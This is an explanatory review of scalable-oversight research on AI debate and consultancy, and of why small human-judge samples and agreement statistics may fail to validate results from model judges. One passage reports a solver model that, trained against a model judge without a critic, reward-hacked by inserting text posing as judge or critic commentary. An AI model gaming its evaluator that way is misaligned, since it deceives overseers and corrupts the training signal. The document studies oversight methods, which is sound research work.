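# Validating model-judge oversight results on small samples of human judges

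## Why oversight experiments use model judges in place of people

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors. Developers train today's systems partly on human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rated highly. This works only while the raters can tell good work from bad. For work that is harder to judge, researchers have proposed protocols, which are set procedures for helping a judge reach an answer. The best known is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge chooses between them. Debate assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

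Most recent debate experiments use a language model as the judge, usually one weaker than the debaters, because human judges are slow and expensive. Many of the methods are still meant for human judges, though, and results from model judges may not hold for people. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by testing the important results on a small sample of human judges.

### How an experiment imitates the problem

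Oversight is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, but experimenters cannot score a judge on such questions. They therefore use questions whose answers they already know, hide those answers from the judge, and make the judge weaker than the AI systems that argue.

One way to weaken the judge is to withhold information. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes debates about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the debaters have read and the judge has not. The debaters can show the judge certified quotations, and a judge who guessed between the two answers would be right half the time. The other way is to use a less skilled judge who sees everything. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argued that experiments need a gap in skill as well, because a superhuman system would probably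 also surpass people in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, follows a programming problem called "Construct a tree" with and without a critic, which shows how the main protocols differ. The problem asks for a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. A stronger model wrote a program that checks only whether s is smaller than n. This check is too weak because the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached by a star-shaped tree, in which the root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains one. With n = 3, for example, no tree can total less than 5, but s = 3 passes the check.

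Under direct answering, the judge gets the problem without any help. In this study the judge tries to solve it, while judges in experiments with two fixed answers pick one of them. Any useful protocol should beat this baseline.

In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. Here the judge reads the program and its author's defence of it. With no critic present, the judge retraced the sample inputs and a trivial edge case, made a table of checks, and accepted the faulty program.

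Under debate, a second copy of the stronger model also examines the program, and in this case it argued that the program was wrong. It pointed to the lower bound for the star-shaped tree and gave an input on which the program fails. The judge rederived the bound, traced the case n = 3, s = 3, and rejected the program. The judge only had to check one inequality and one small case rather than solve the whole problem.

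How experimenters assign answers to debaters and consultants affects the comparison between debate and consultancy. In the main design of Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, every question has two candidate answers, and the consultant argues once for the right one and once for the wrong one. This imitates a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the feedback doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It also makes consultancy easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of interventions for people who take advice from an AI system, earlier work by Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. Elasky and colleagues instead let the consultant defend its own answer, which makes consultancy harder for debate to beat.

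### Judge accuracy and protocol effect

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. A protocol effect is the difference in judge accuracy between two protocols with the same kind of judge.

In an invented example, a model judge decides 100 two-answer questions after debate and gets 74 right, an accuracy of 74%. Consultancy needs two runs per question, one with the consultant arguing for the right answer and one with the consultant arguing for the wrong one. The judge is right 90 times in the first set of runs and 38 times in the second, so accuracy is (90 + 38) / 200 = 64%. The protocol effect of debate over consultancy is 74 − 64 = 10 percentage points. If the same judge scores 71% by answering directly, the effect of debate over direct answering is only 3 points.

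Now suppose that people judge the same material and score 82% after debate and 78% after consultancy. They beat the model judge under both protocols, but their protocol effect is 4 points, less than half the model's. An experimenter who wants to know whether debate helps people needs the human protocol effect, which can't be inferred from the model judge's accuracy.

### What model judges made affordable

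Model judges made possible the scale of the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which took about 5 million model calls. The study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each, ranging from reading comprehension with a hidden article to mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 produced the arguments over three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, though only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image questions.

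The main comparison alone would have been daunting for a human team. It covered nine tasks of 128 questions each, or 1,152 questions. With one direct answer, two consultancies and one debate per question, a single judge would have had to give 4,608 verdicts, before any repetition. The study then varied the number of rounds, the number of drafts a debater chose from, the examples in the judge's prompt, whether the judge wrote out its reasoning, whether debaters spoke in turn or simultaneously, and the order of the answers. Almost none of these changes made much difference, which is useful to know, but few funders would pay human judges to find it out.

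The paper uses models instead of a weaker group of people "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed". Model judges can also be reused on the same question. A person who has read a debate on a question can't then judge it afresh under consultancy, whereas a model starts each time from the same weights and prompt. Human studies have to be designed around this problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave each participant a single debate and collected 507 human decisions, compared with more than 75,000 from models.

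In the 2024 study, debate beat consultancy across the tasks. Whether it beat direct answering depended on the task and on the judge, which makes the results harder to generalise to people. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. On the text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and both Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better without it. The study discounts those last two results on the grounds that Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. That is reasonable, but the sign of the effect still changed with the choice of model, and replacing a model judge with a person is a much larger change than replacing one model with another.

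Kenton and colleagues had reason to suspect that their model judges underestimated how well debate works. Developers tune and select language models largely on how well they answer direct questions, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to the models. The researchers propose training judges on debates and "conducting studies with human judges to compare to", and they list the lack of human judges among the paper's limitations. They also noticed that the Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because models favour text from their own family, a bias human judges would not have.

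### The debate studies of 2025 and 2026

Most later work has also used model judges. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge 100 school-level mathematics questions under ten protocol settings, with three models as debaters or consultants, each with and without a calculator. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) based its debate game on the 2024 DeepMind set-up and varied the strength of both the judge model and the debater models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Haiku to judge debates on 145 moral and opinion questions. Those questions have no correct answer, so the study could measure persuasion but not judge accuracy. A few studies did use human judges. In one of them, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*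 (2025), the judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the source of the tree example, is the fullest recent comparison of protocols. It paired five stronger debater models with five weaker judge models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages their performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting every answer. Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two.

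Debate helped in the pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one failed case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program broke at n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection after writing a table that credited the program with a special rule for that input, which the code did not contain. Among that model's correct verdicts, the share that involved real checking fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate. Elasky and colleagues offer this account of when debate helps as a hypothesis, because there were only five pairings and the more capable models were all in the successful ones. If it holds, the value of debate to a human judge would depend on whether people check the critic's claims, and a model judge's habits are poor evidence about that.

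Other researchers want to train debaters, which requires many more verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well. When a judge supplies the score, every attempt needs a verdict. By 2024, Arnesen and colleagues had trained debaters against copies of themselves (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*).

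In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) worked with a much more capable model on competition-style mathematics. The model plays both solver and critic, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether the solver's final answer is right. The judge votes eight times on each attempt. If six votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

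Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern called reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on the true answers. The solver trained without a critic used crude methods, inserting passages that posed as commentary from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its attempts contained them. Such passages would probably fool few people, but people have other weaknesses, and training against a model judge gives a debater no chance to find them. The paper acknowledges that its judge and debaters share similar designs and training data, and that a gap between people and superhuman AI may produce different failures.

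Even an experiment without training can require more judgments than people could make. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, for a total of 50,000 complete debates per question. Generating them cost about $500 and judging them about $3. At one minute per debate, a single reader would need more than 800 hours. The method also relies on the probability that the judge model assigns to each verdict, which is a finer measure than the yes or no a person would normally give.

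In a blog post with the same title as the DeepMind training paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton question whether people should be the judges at all. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and they call fast human judgements on such tasks "hopelessly impractical". They expect current models to supply the reward for training the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. On that view, the model is the intended judge, not a substitute for a person. The audit would still need human judgements, but any difference between human and model judges would be investigated item by item as a possible fault in the model. The protocol's effect on human judges would matter less.

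### The hybrid design

In the hybrid design, researchers first screen many protocols, debaters and settings with model judges, and use the results to choose which protocols go on to human testing. They then collect a confirmation sample, a smaller set of human judgements on the chosen protocols, to test whether the protocol effect that appeared with model judges also appears with people. Where a person and a model have judged the same item, the difference between their verdicts also gives an estimate of the model's error, which researchers can use to correct the far larger set of items that only the model judged. If the 2024 suspicion about model judges is right, screening may eliminate a protocol that helps people but does little for models before it is tested with people.

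## What a small human sample is asked to confirm

When researchers write that human judges "confirmed" a result from model judges, they may mean that people reach a certain accuracy under a protocol, that one protocol beats another for people too, that it does so by a similar margin, or that people would rank a whole list of protocols in the same order. Each of these claims needs different human data, and in the published experiments one often holds where another fails.

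### Four claims that come apart

Three studies gave similar material to human and model judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about stories the judge could not see, with GPT-4-Turbo as the model judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used factual claims about COVID-19, and its model judges included Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Carro and colleagues asked about little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Sonnet 4 among the judges. The table gives judge accuracy in per cent and the protocol effect of debate over consultancy in percentage points.

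| Task | Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Protocol effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories | People | 78 | 88 | 10 |
| Hidden stories | GPT-4-Turbo | 54 | 76 | 22 |
| COVID-19 claims | People | 60.0 | 70.1 | 10.1 |
| COVID-19 claims | Qwen2.5-7B | 51.7 | 70.7 | 19.0 |
| Little-known developments | People | 48.8 | 57.6 | 8.9 |
| Little-known developments | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.6 | 78.9 | 2.4 |

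To establish the level of human accuracy under a protocol, researchers only need people to judge under that protocol. On the COVID-19 claims, Qwen and people were almost equally accurate after debate, so an experimenter who tested only debate would have called Qwen a good stand-in for people. But under consultancy, Qwen did eight points worse than people, so its protocol effect was nearly twice theirs. The level of accuracy also depends on what judges knew beforehand. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 scored far higher than people after debate, but it had been right 85.3% of the time before it read anything.

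Checking the sign of a protocol effect requires human verdicts under both protocols on comparable questions. On the hidden stories, the sign was the same for GPT-4-Turbo as for people, although the model's accuracy was 12 points lower than theirs after debate and 24 points lower after consultancy. Whether people confirm a model judge's result can also depend on which protocols are compared. In Carro and colleagues' data, debate beat consultancy for both people and Claude. The researchers also recorded each judge's answer before the debate, which they treat as equivalent to direct answering. Against that baseline, people improved from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) and GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). A team could therefore have reported that people confirmed its result if it had screened with GPT-5.2, but not if it had screened with Claude.

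Confirming the size of an effect takes the same two sets of human verdicts but many more of them, because halving the margin of error requires four times as many. Size matters whenever a protocol takes up people's time, as in the COVID-19 study, where a session took about 11 minutes. On the hidden stories, debate's advantage over consultancy was more than twice as large for the model judge as for human judges. But in the same study, debate beat direct answering by 28 points for both, raising accuracy from 48% to 76% for the model and from 60% to 88% for people.

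Research outside oversight suggests that language models often exaggerate human effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to use language models as simulated participants in social science. In one set of 156 studies, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people, and they overestimated the size of human effects. Researchers can't simply scale a model's margin down, because judging a debate is a different task from taking part in a psychology experiment, and Claude's effect in the table is smaller than the human one.

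A ranking is the most demanding claim to confirm because it needs human verdicts on every protocol, including the poor ones. Carro and colleagues tested five arrangements both with people and with copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had prior beliefs written into their prompts. Human accuracy was 65.3% when a group voted after the debate with votes weighted by confidence, 62.5% with plain voting, 62.2% after group discussion, 57.6% for a single judge after debate and 48.8% after consultancy. The figures for Claude, in the same order, were 55.3%, 53.8%, 50.0%, 50.8% and 48.0%. The two rankings match except for the order of group discussion and the single judge after debate, which nearly tied for Claude. But no arrangement significantly improved Claude's accuracy, while both kinds of voting raised human accuracy by nearly 20 points. The ranking therefore roughly held, but the size of the improvement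 did not. Some neighbouring protocols differ by less than a point, so neither ranking is firm.

### Three uses of the same verdicts

Suppose that researchers have collected 200 human verdicts. What they do with them matters most when people and the model disagree.

Researchers can check how often the model agrees with people and, if agreement is high enough, rely on the model from then on. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "validate-then-simulate". They argue that it can serve exploratory work but is unsuitable for confirming a result, because it cannot rule out systematic bias. Kim (2026) objects in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that researchers often collect human ratings on whatever items are convenient, compare agreement with a threshold and then discard the ratings. Agreement on one kind of item may also be a poor guide to agreement on another. In a study of empathic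 communication that Kim cites, agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions, where 1 is perfect. Arawjo (2026) demonstrates in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that even a judge with "substantial agreement" can produce a false finding.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a stricter version. Researchers calibrate the model on human data, then test whether its estimate of an effect lies within a fixed margin of the human estimate, and use the model only if it passes. The paper excludes safety-critical claims that lack independent human validation, which would include many claims about AI oversight.

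Researchers can instead repeat the key comparison with human judges alone. Khan and colleagues tuned their debaters with model judges, then tested debate and consultancy with people. Debate outperformed consultancy both when people read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the AI systems (p = 0.048). The model judges had influenced what people saw, but the human result included none of their verdicts, so it would have stood even if the two kinds of judge had disagreed. The drawback is that the result's precision depends entirely on the human sample.

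The remaining option is to correct the model's estimate, using its errors on the items that people also judged. Kim treats human ratings as the quantity of interest and model ratings as auxiliary information. Where people and the model often disagree, the model adds little precision, but the result is still an estimate of human ratings. This works only if researchers control which items people judge, for instance by drawing them at random.

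A team can use the same human sample to repeat the comparison and to correct the model, reporting the human result first and then the combined estimate. Relying on the model after an agreement check differs from both uses because human data no longer affect the results after the check.

### The argument for the hybrid design

The case for screening with models and confirming with people rests on four premises:

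1. Human judgements are the scarce input.
2. Model judges order protocols roughly as people do.
3. The shortlist that model judges produce therefore contains what works for people.
4. A small human sample can detect a wrong ordering or a bad shortlist.

Human judgements take a lot of time and effort to collect. Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of annotator time, and only 953 of their 6,476 human judgements came from the final test. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* began with 650 candidates and ended with 68 qualified judges. But much of this effort goes into recruiting and training, so a team that already has trained judges can add a protocol with less effort. Screening out protocols beforehand then saves less effort than the number discarded suggests. Human judgements also would not be the limiting resource if something else ran out first, such as suitable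 questions. Khan and colleagues could use each story only once with human judges, which left them 200 questions for all their human experiments.

Model judges will rank protocols differently from people if debate helps people in a way that doesn't help models. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their model judges had little to gain because the relevant facts were probably in their training data. Kenton and colleagues suspected instead that judging debates is an unfamiliar task for models. Weak judges can also fail in ways that people may not. The score of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read debates.

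A shortlist can work even when much of the ranking is wrong, since it only has to include one effective protocol. It fails when the effective protocol falls below the cut-off. If a team had screened Carro and colleagues' protocols with Claude Sonnet 4 and kept only those that beat direct answering, it would have discarded debate, which raised human accuracy by 16 points. The team would have kept debate if it had used GPT-5.2 as the judge or consultancy as the baseline.

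The most doubtful part of the argument is that a small sample would catch such a mistake. One difficulty is that small samples give imprecise estimates. The percentages Carro and colleagues report correspond to about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. By the usual calculation, the 8.9-point difference between those groups has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is compatible with no effect. Their significant result is the improvement within the debate group, which had started ten points below the consultancy group.

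More human data would fix the precision, but if people judge only the shortlisted protocols, their results cannot reveal that a better one was dropped. If every shortlisted protocol fails with people, the team learns that something went wrong, but if one works moderately well, the team has no reason to look again at the rejects. To catch the mistake of dropping a better protocol, the team would also have to test some of the rejected ones with people.

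### Whose judgement counts

A result from human judges describes the people who took part. Carro and colleagues recruited first-language English speakers through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Khan and colleagues trained 30 annotators over several weeks and kept 21. They chose people who agreed with one another and gave good explanations, and deliberately ignored whether the answers were right. Their 88% is therefore a result for trained and selected judges. The two studies also used different tasks, so the gap between Khan and colleagues' 88% and Carro and colleagues' 57.6% doesn't measure the value of training.

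Judges' beliefs also affect the result. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and with sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points in the mainstream group and by 4.7 points among the sceptics, where the difference was not significant (p = 0.2). The overall effect of 10 points averages the two groups, and would have been about 13 points if four in five judges had held mainstream views. Researchers have to decide whose judgement they want to predict before they recruit, and the sensible choice is the people who would do the overseeing in practice.

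Those people may be experts. Kim is thinking of clinical uses of AI, where only a specialist can tell whether an output is adequate. Debate, however, is meant for judges who know less than the debaters, and results from crowdworkers may not carry over to a specialist who could have answered the question without help. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, cite interviews that revealed confusion among practitioners about what expertise annotators need. They also question whether human ratings should be the standard for model judges, given how inconsistently researchers collect them.

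Debate experiments partly avoid that objection because they score every judge against known answers, but agreement checks do not, since they treat the human verdict as the standard even when it is wrong. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants. Such a model could match people perfectly only by making more mistakes. Its extra accuracy is a defect when the goal is to predict how people will judge, but an advantage when the goal is to oversee another AI system.

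Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect models to do the judging during training, and Elasky and colleagues study debate as a way for a weak model to label a stronger model's answers, "not mainly as human assistance". The relevant figure is then the accuracy of the model that will do the labelling. A protocol's effect on human judges is poor evidence of that accuracy, and Carro and colleagues caution against assuming that the benefits they found for people extend to AI supervisors. People would still be needed where no answer key exists, but to supply the reference answers against which researchers score the model, and they should have the full material and as much time as they need to do so.

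## Why agreement between model and human judges is not enough

A model judge can agree with human judges on nearly every item and still favour the wrong protocol. Agreement measures how often individual verdicts match, whereas an oversight experiment compares protocols. Some researchers nevertheless rely on a model judge once it agrees with people often enough.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

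Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. In an invented example, a person and a model judge each read the same 100 consultancies and decide whether to accept the consultant's answer.

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Person rejects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 20 = 80 items, so raw agreement is 80%. Much of this could be luck, because both judges accept most answers. Two judges who each accepted 70% of items at random would both accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of them and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, for an agreement of 58%. Cohen's kappa (κ) takes this into account. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

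κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each judge had accepted 88 of the 100 items, with 78 joint acceptances and 2 joint rejections, raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance alone would produce 79%, so κ would be 0.05.

Many researchers describe κ with Landis and Koch's labels: "moderate" from 0.41, "substantial" from 0.61 and "almost perfect" from 0.81. For ratings on a scale, they often use weighted κ, which counts close ratings as partial agreement.

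### The case for substitution

Human judges also disagree with one another, so perfect agreement is too strict a standard for a model. If two judges agree on 80% of items and a model agrees with each of them on 80%, the model matches each judge as well as the other judge does.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, testing 11 models on 20 sets of human annotations. They also measured how well a single person matched the pooled human answer in the sets where several people had judged each item. On one set of summaries, GPT-4o had a κ of 0.72, against 0.74 for a single person. On generated recipes, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.78, against 0.65 for a single person. But on one set of dialogues, its κ was only 0.05, against 0.58 for a single person, and on some safety judgements it agreed with people less often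 than expected by chance. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may do better. None of the 20 datasets involved judging a debate.

A model may be a better judge than the people a team can afford to hire. Arawjo cites a study by Kumar and colleagues in which model judges outperformed crowdworkers at judging empathy in text chats.

Training might also make model judges better stand-ins for human judges, as Kenton and colleagues suggested. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, reported that their team was training its model judges to be "better proxies of human judges". No results from that training have appeared. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that the team had not yet published its recent debate experiments, and they did not mention trained judges.

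### Deciding when agreement is high enough

Teams usually test a model judge against a threshold. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a practitioner who relies on a model judge only if its estimated reliability exceeds a level fixed in advance. A team could also set the threshold at the level of agreement between two people, similar to the comparison by Bavaresco and colleagues.

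Human samples for these checks are often small. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), 19 undergraduates judged responses to 40 mathematics questions, with each student judging 16 items. The researchers measured agreement (κ) between the students and three models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, to find which set-up came closest to human judgement. When researchers choose the best of several set-ups this way, its agreement on the same items tends to overstate its true agreement.

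A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of agreement. If the κ of 0.52 in the example above came from 40 items instead of 100, its margin of error would be about 0.3. The true value could be anywhere from 0.23, which is poor, to 0.82, which counts as "almost perfect".

Unell and colleagues try to reduce this error by choosing the items for human annotation more carefully. Their method draws 20 random subsets and measures how well the model judge agrees with other models on each one. People then annotate the subset where this agreement is closest to its value on the full set. Across 15 datasets and four measures of reliability, the average error was 18.7% lower than with a random subset. The improvement was smaller when the task was to decide whether a judge had passed a threshold. The method also makes it harder to use the same annotations to correct the model's scores, because the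 standard corrections need a plain random sample.

The comparison with human ratings can also be flawed. Chehbouni and colleagues cite SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of summaries. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and scored each from 1 to 5. Later studies checked model judges against those ratings but asked the models to score summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and sometimes with a different definition of fluency. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that correlations can look artificially high when the human raters are very unsure. Bavaresco and colleagues add that people and models may agree because they share biases.

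A model's agreement with itself also can't replace agreement with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers three times each. One gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and the other on 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. Human disagreement can't explain these low correlations, because the nine human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967.

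### How a protocol effect can change sign

The comparison between protocols can still come out wrong even if the human verdicts are sound, the sample is large, and the model agrees with people more often than most people agree with one another. This happens in the following invented experiment, which has 100 questions under each protocol.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 70 |
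| Only the person right | 10 | 0 |
| Only the model right | 0 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 25 |
| Human accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Model accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 95% |

Protocol A is better by 10 points with human judges, but protocol B is better by 5 points with the model judge. Yet κ between the human and model judges, calculated on whether each verdict was right, is 0.74 under A and 0.88 under B, which Landis and Koch would call "substantial" and "almost perfect".

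The reversal happens because the person is right in every disagreement under A, while the model is right in every disagreement under B. Agreement measures how often the two differ, but not which one is right when they do.

On questions with two answers, the model's accuracy can differ from human accuracy by no more than the share of items on which they disagree. The error in the protocol effect is therefore at most the sum of the two disagreement rates. Here that is 10 + 5 = 15 points, which is exactly the distance from +10 to −5. Agreement alone can guarantee the sign of a 10-point human effect only if the two disagreement rates total less than 10%, which means agreement must average more than 95%.

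Few models could pass that test, and a small sample could hardly show that a model had passed. Even if a person and a model agreed on all 30 items in a sample, they might still disagree on more than 9% of items in general. The researchers would need to rule this out under both protocols.

Low agreement can be harmless. Suppose that under each protocol, the human judge is right and the model wrong on 15 of 100 questions, and the model is right and the human wrong on another 15. They agree on only 70% of questions, but their accuracy is the same under each protocol, so both give the same estimate of the protocol effect.

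Collecting more model verdicts doesn't correct an error that favors one protocol. The model's 5-point margin for B would not be significant with 100 questions per protocol (p is about 0.43), but it would be with 1,000 (p is about 0.01), and the researchers would then have strong statistical support for the wrong conclusion.

Even if a model agrees with one person as well as another person does, that is not enough to justify replacing a group of people with the model. The second person may be just as biased as the model, but a human study averages over many people, whose individual biases partly cancel out, while a thousand verdicts from one model all share the same biases.

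An overall agreement figure can also hide large differences between types of item, such as the range in weighted κ from 0.17 to 0.86 that Kim cites. This matters in an oversight experiment because different protocols give the judge different things to read. A model might agree closely with human judges on a single consultant's argument but poorly on a three-round debate, and a pooled κ would not show the difference. Kim also notes that high agreement doesn't establish that people and the model are judging the same quality.

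### False positives in simulation

Arawjo used simulations to measure how often a biased model judge leads to a false finding. The paper accompanies evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations generate human scores for groups that do not truly differ, then add bias and random noise to produce the model's scores. The bias is an error such as a shift in favour of one group, and the noise ranges from almost none to so much that the judge is hardly better than chance. Standard significance tests then compare the groups on the model's scores alone. A sound test would report a difference 5% of the time.

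The tests on raw model scores reported differences far more often than that, and on many measures high agreement made matters worse:

- On ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when weighted κ was around 0.80 to 0.90. They returned to the normal 5% only above 0.99.
- On ratings from 1 to 7, the peak was higher still, at 0.92 to 0.95.
- On continuous scores, the risk rose steadily with the correlation between model and human scores.
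- On yes-or-no verdicts, a higher κ did reduce the risk, but a κ of 0.81 still came with a false-positive rate of about 37% in one case.

Raw agreement was no safer to rely on with rating scales. When the bias was large, the same percentage agreement could come with almost no risk of error or with near-certain error.

A short calculation shows how the false-positive rate can peak at high agreement. Take two groups of 200 items with the same average human score, and a model that scores one group too high by 0.3 standard deviations. If the model adds little noise (0.3 standard deviations), its scores correlate with human scores at about 0.95, and a standard test reports a false difference about 82% of the time. If it adds a lot of noise (2 standard deviations), the correlation falls to about 0.45 and the false-positive rate to about 27%. Noise lowers agreement, but it also makes the bias less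 likely to produce a significant difference, so a more precise judge with the same bias produces more false findings.

Correlation does not detect the bias because it only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Weighted κ penalises a shift between them, but only slightly if the shift is small. Risk probably falls above 0.99 because of rounding. When there is almost no noise, a bias of less than half a point disappears once the model has to give a whole number.

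Yes-or-no verdicts are different because every biased verdict is also a disagreement, so the higher κ is, the less biased the verdicts can be. Judge accuracy depends on these verdicts, so the most alarming curves apply less to debate experiments than to studies that use ratings or a judge's stated confidence.

Arawjo concludes that no level of agreement justifies running tests on uncorrected model scores alone. Arawjo's simulations support this only where the model's bias differs between the groups being compared. A bias that affects both groups equally cancels out, and in control runs without bias the tests behaved normally. Oversight experiments do show biases that differ between groups. On Khan and colleagues' hidden stories, GPT-4-Turbo fell further behind human judges after consultancy than after debate, so its results exaggerated the advantage of debate but did not reverse it.

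### A false finding from real scores

Arawjo also uses real scores to demonstrate the problem, in an invented story about a researcher. Trained raters had scored 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. The average scores for the four topics were between 3.06 and 3.15 on a five-point scale, with no significant difference (p = 0.47).

The researcher in the story can't grade 860 essays by hand and follows what many would call good practice. Six language models from different providers score every essay, and the researcher averages their scores. Two people score 30 randomly chosen essays per topic without knowing which topic group each essay came from. Weighted κ between the people and the models is 0.66, or "substantial agreement". The researcher then runs standard tests on the model scores and finds a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019) and significant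 differences between three of the six pairs of topics.

The difference comes from the models, which scored essays on one topic, "Being busy", 0.15 points too high on average and essays on another, "Distance learning", 0.06 points too low. Such small errors barely affect κ, but with 860 essays they are enough to produce a statistically significant result.

When Arawjo used the 120 human-scored essays to correct the model scores, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo then repeated the human sampling 300 times. The median agreement was κ = 0.63, which would usually have reassured the researcher. But the uncorrected analysis didn't use the human scores, so it gave the same false finding every time. The corrected analysis gave a false finding in 3.7% of repetitions, the same rate as tests on the human scores alone.

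Arawjo chose these four topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the demonstration shows that such a mistake can happen, but not how often. Still, an oversight team could easily make the same mistake when comparing four protocols.

Bias can also hide a real effect. In another of Arawjo's examples, with simulated data, a student tests whether new style rules improve written feedback. The rules raise its true quality by 1.5 points out of 25, but they also shorten the text, and the model judge favors long answers, so its scores show practically no difference (−0.08 points). A check on 15 items per version gives a reassuring agreement of 0.83, yet correcting the scores with those same items raises the estimated improvement to 1.43 points. This is an extreme case, because Arawjo set the bias to cancel the effect almost exactly. In the hybrid design, a team that screened with this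 judge would discard a method that works.

### What agreement is still good for

Low agreement can reveal a faulty prompt, a misunderstood scale or a model too weak for the task before a team spends money on a large study. Arawjo also gives ρ² thresholds below which a model's scores are not worth correcting.

Agreement with human judges can help a team choose between model judges or improve a prompt, as long as the team estimates the judge's errors on separate items. If the team adjusts the judge until it agrees with the human sample and then estimates its error rate on that same sample, the estimate will be too low.

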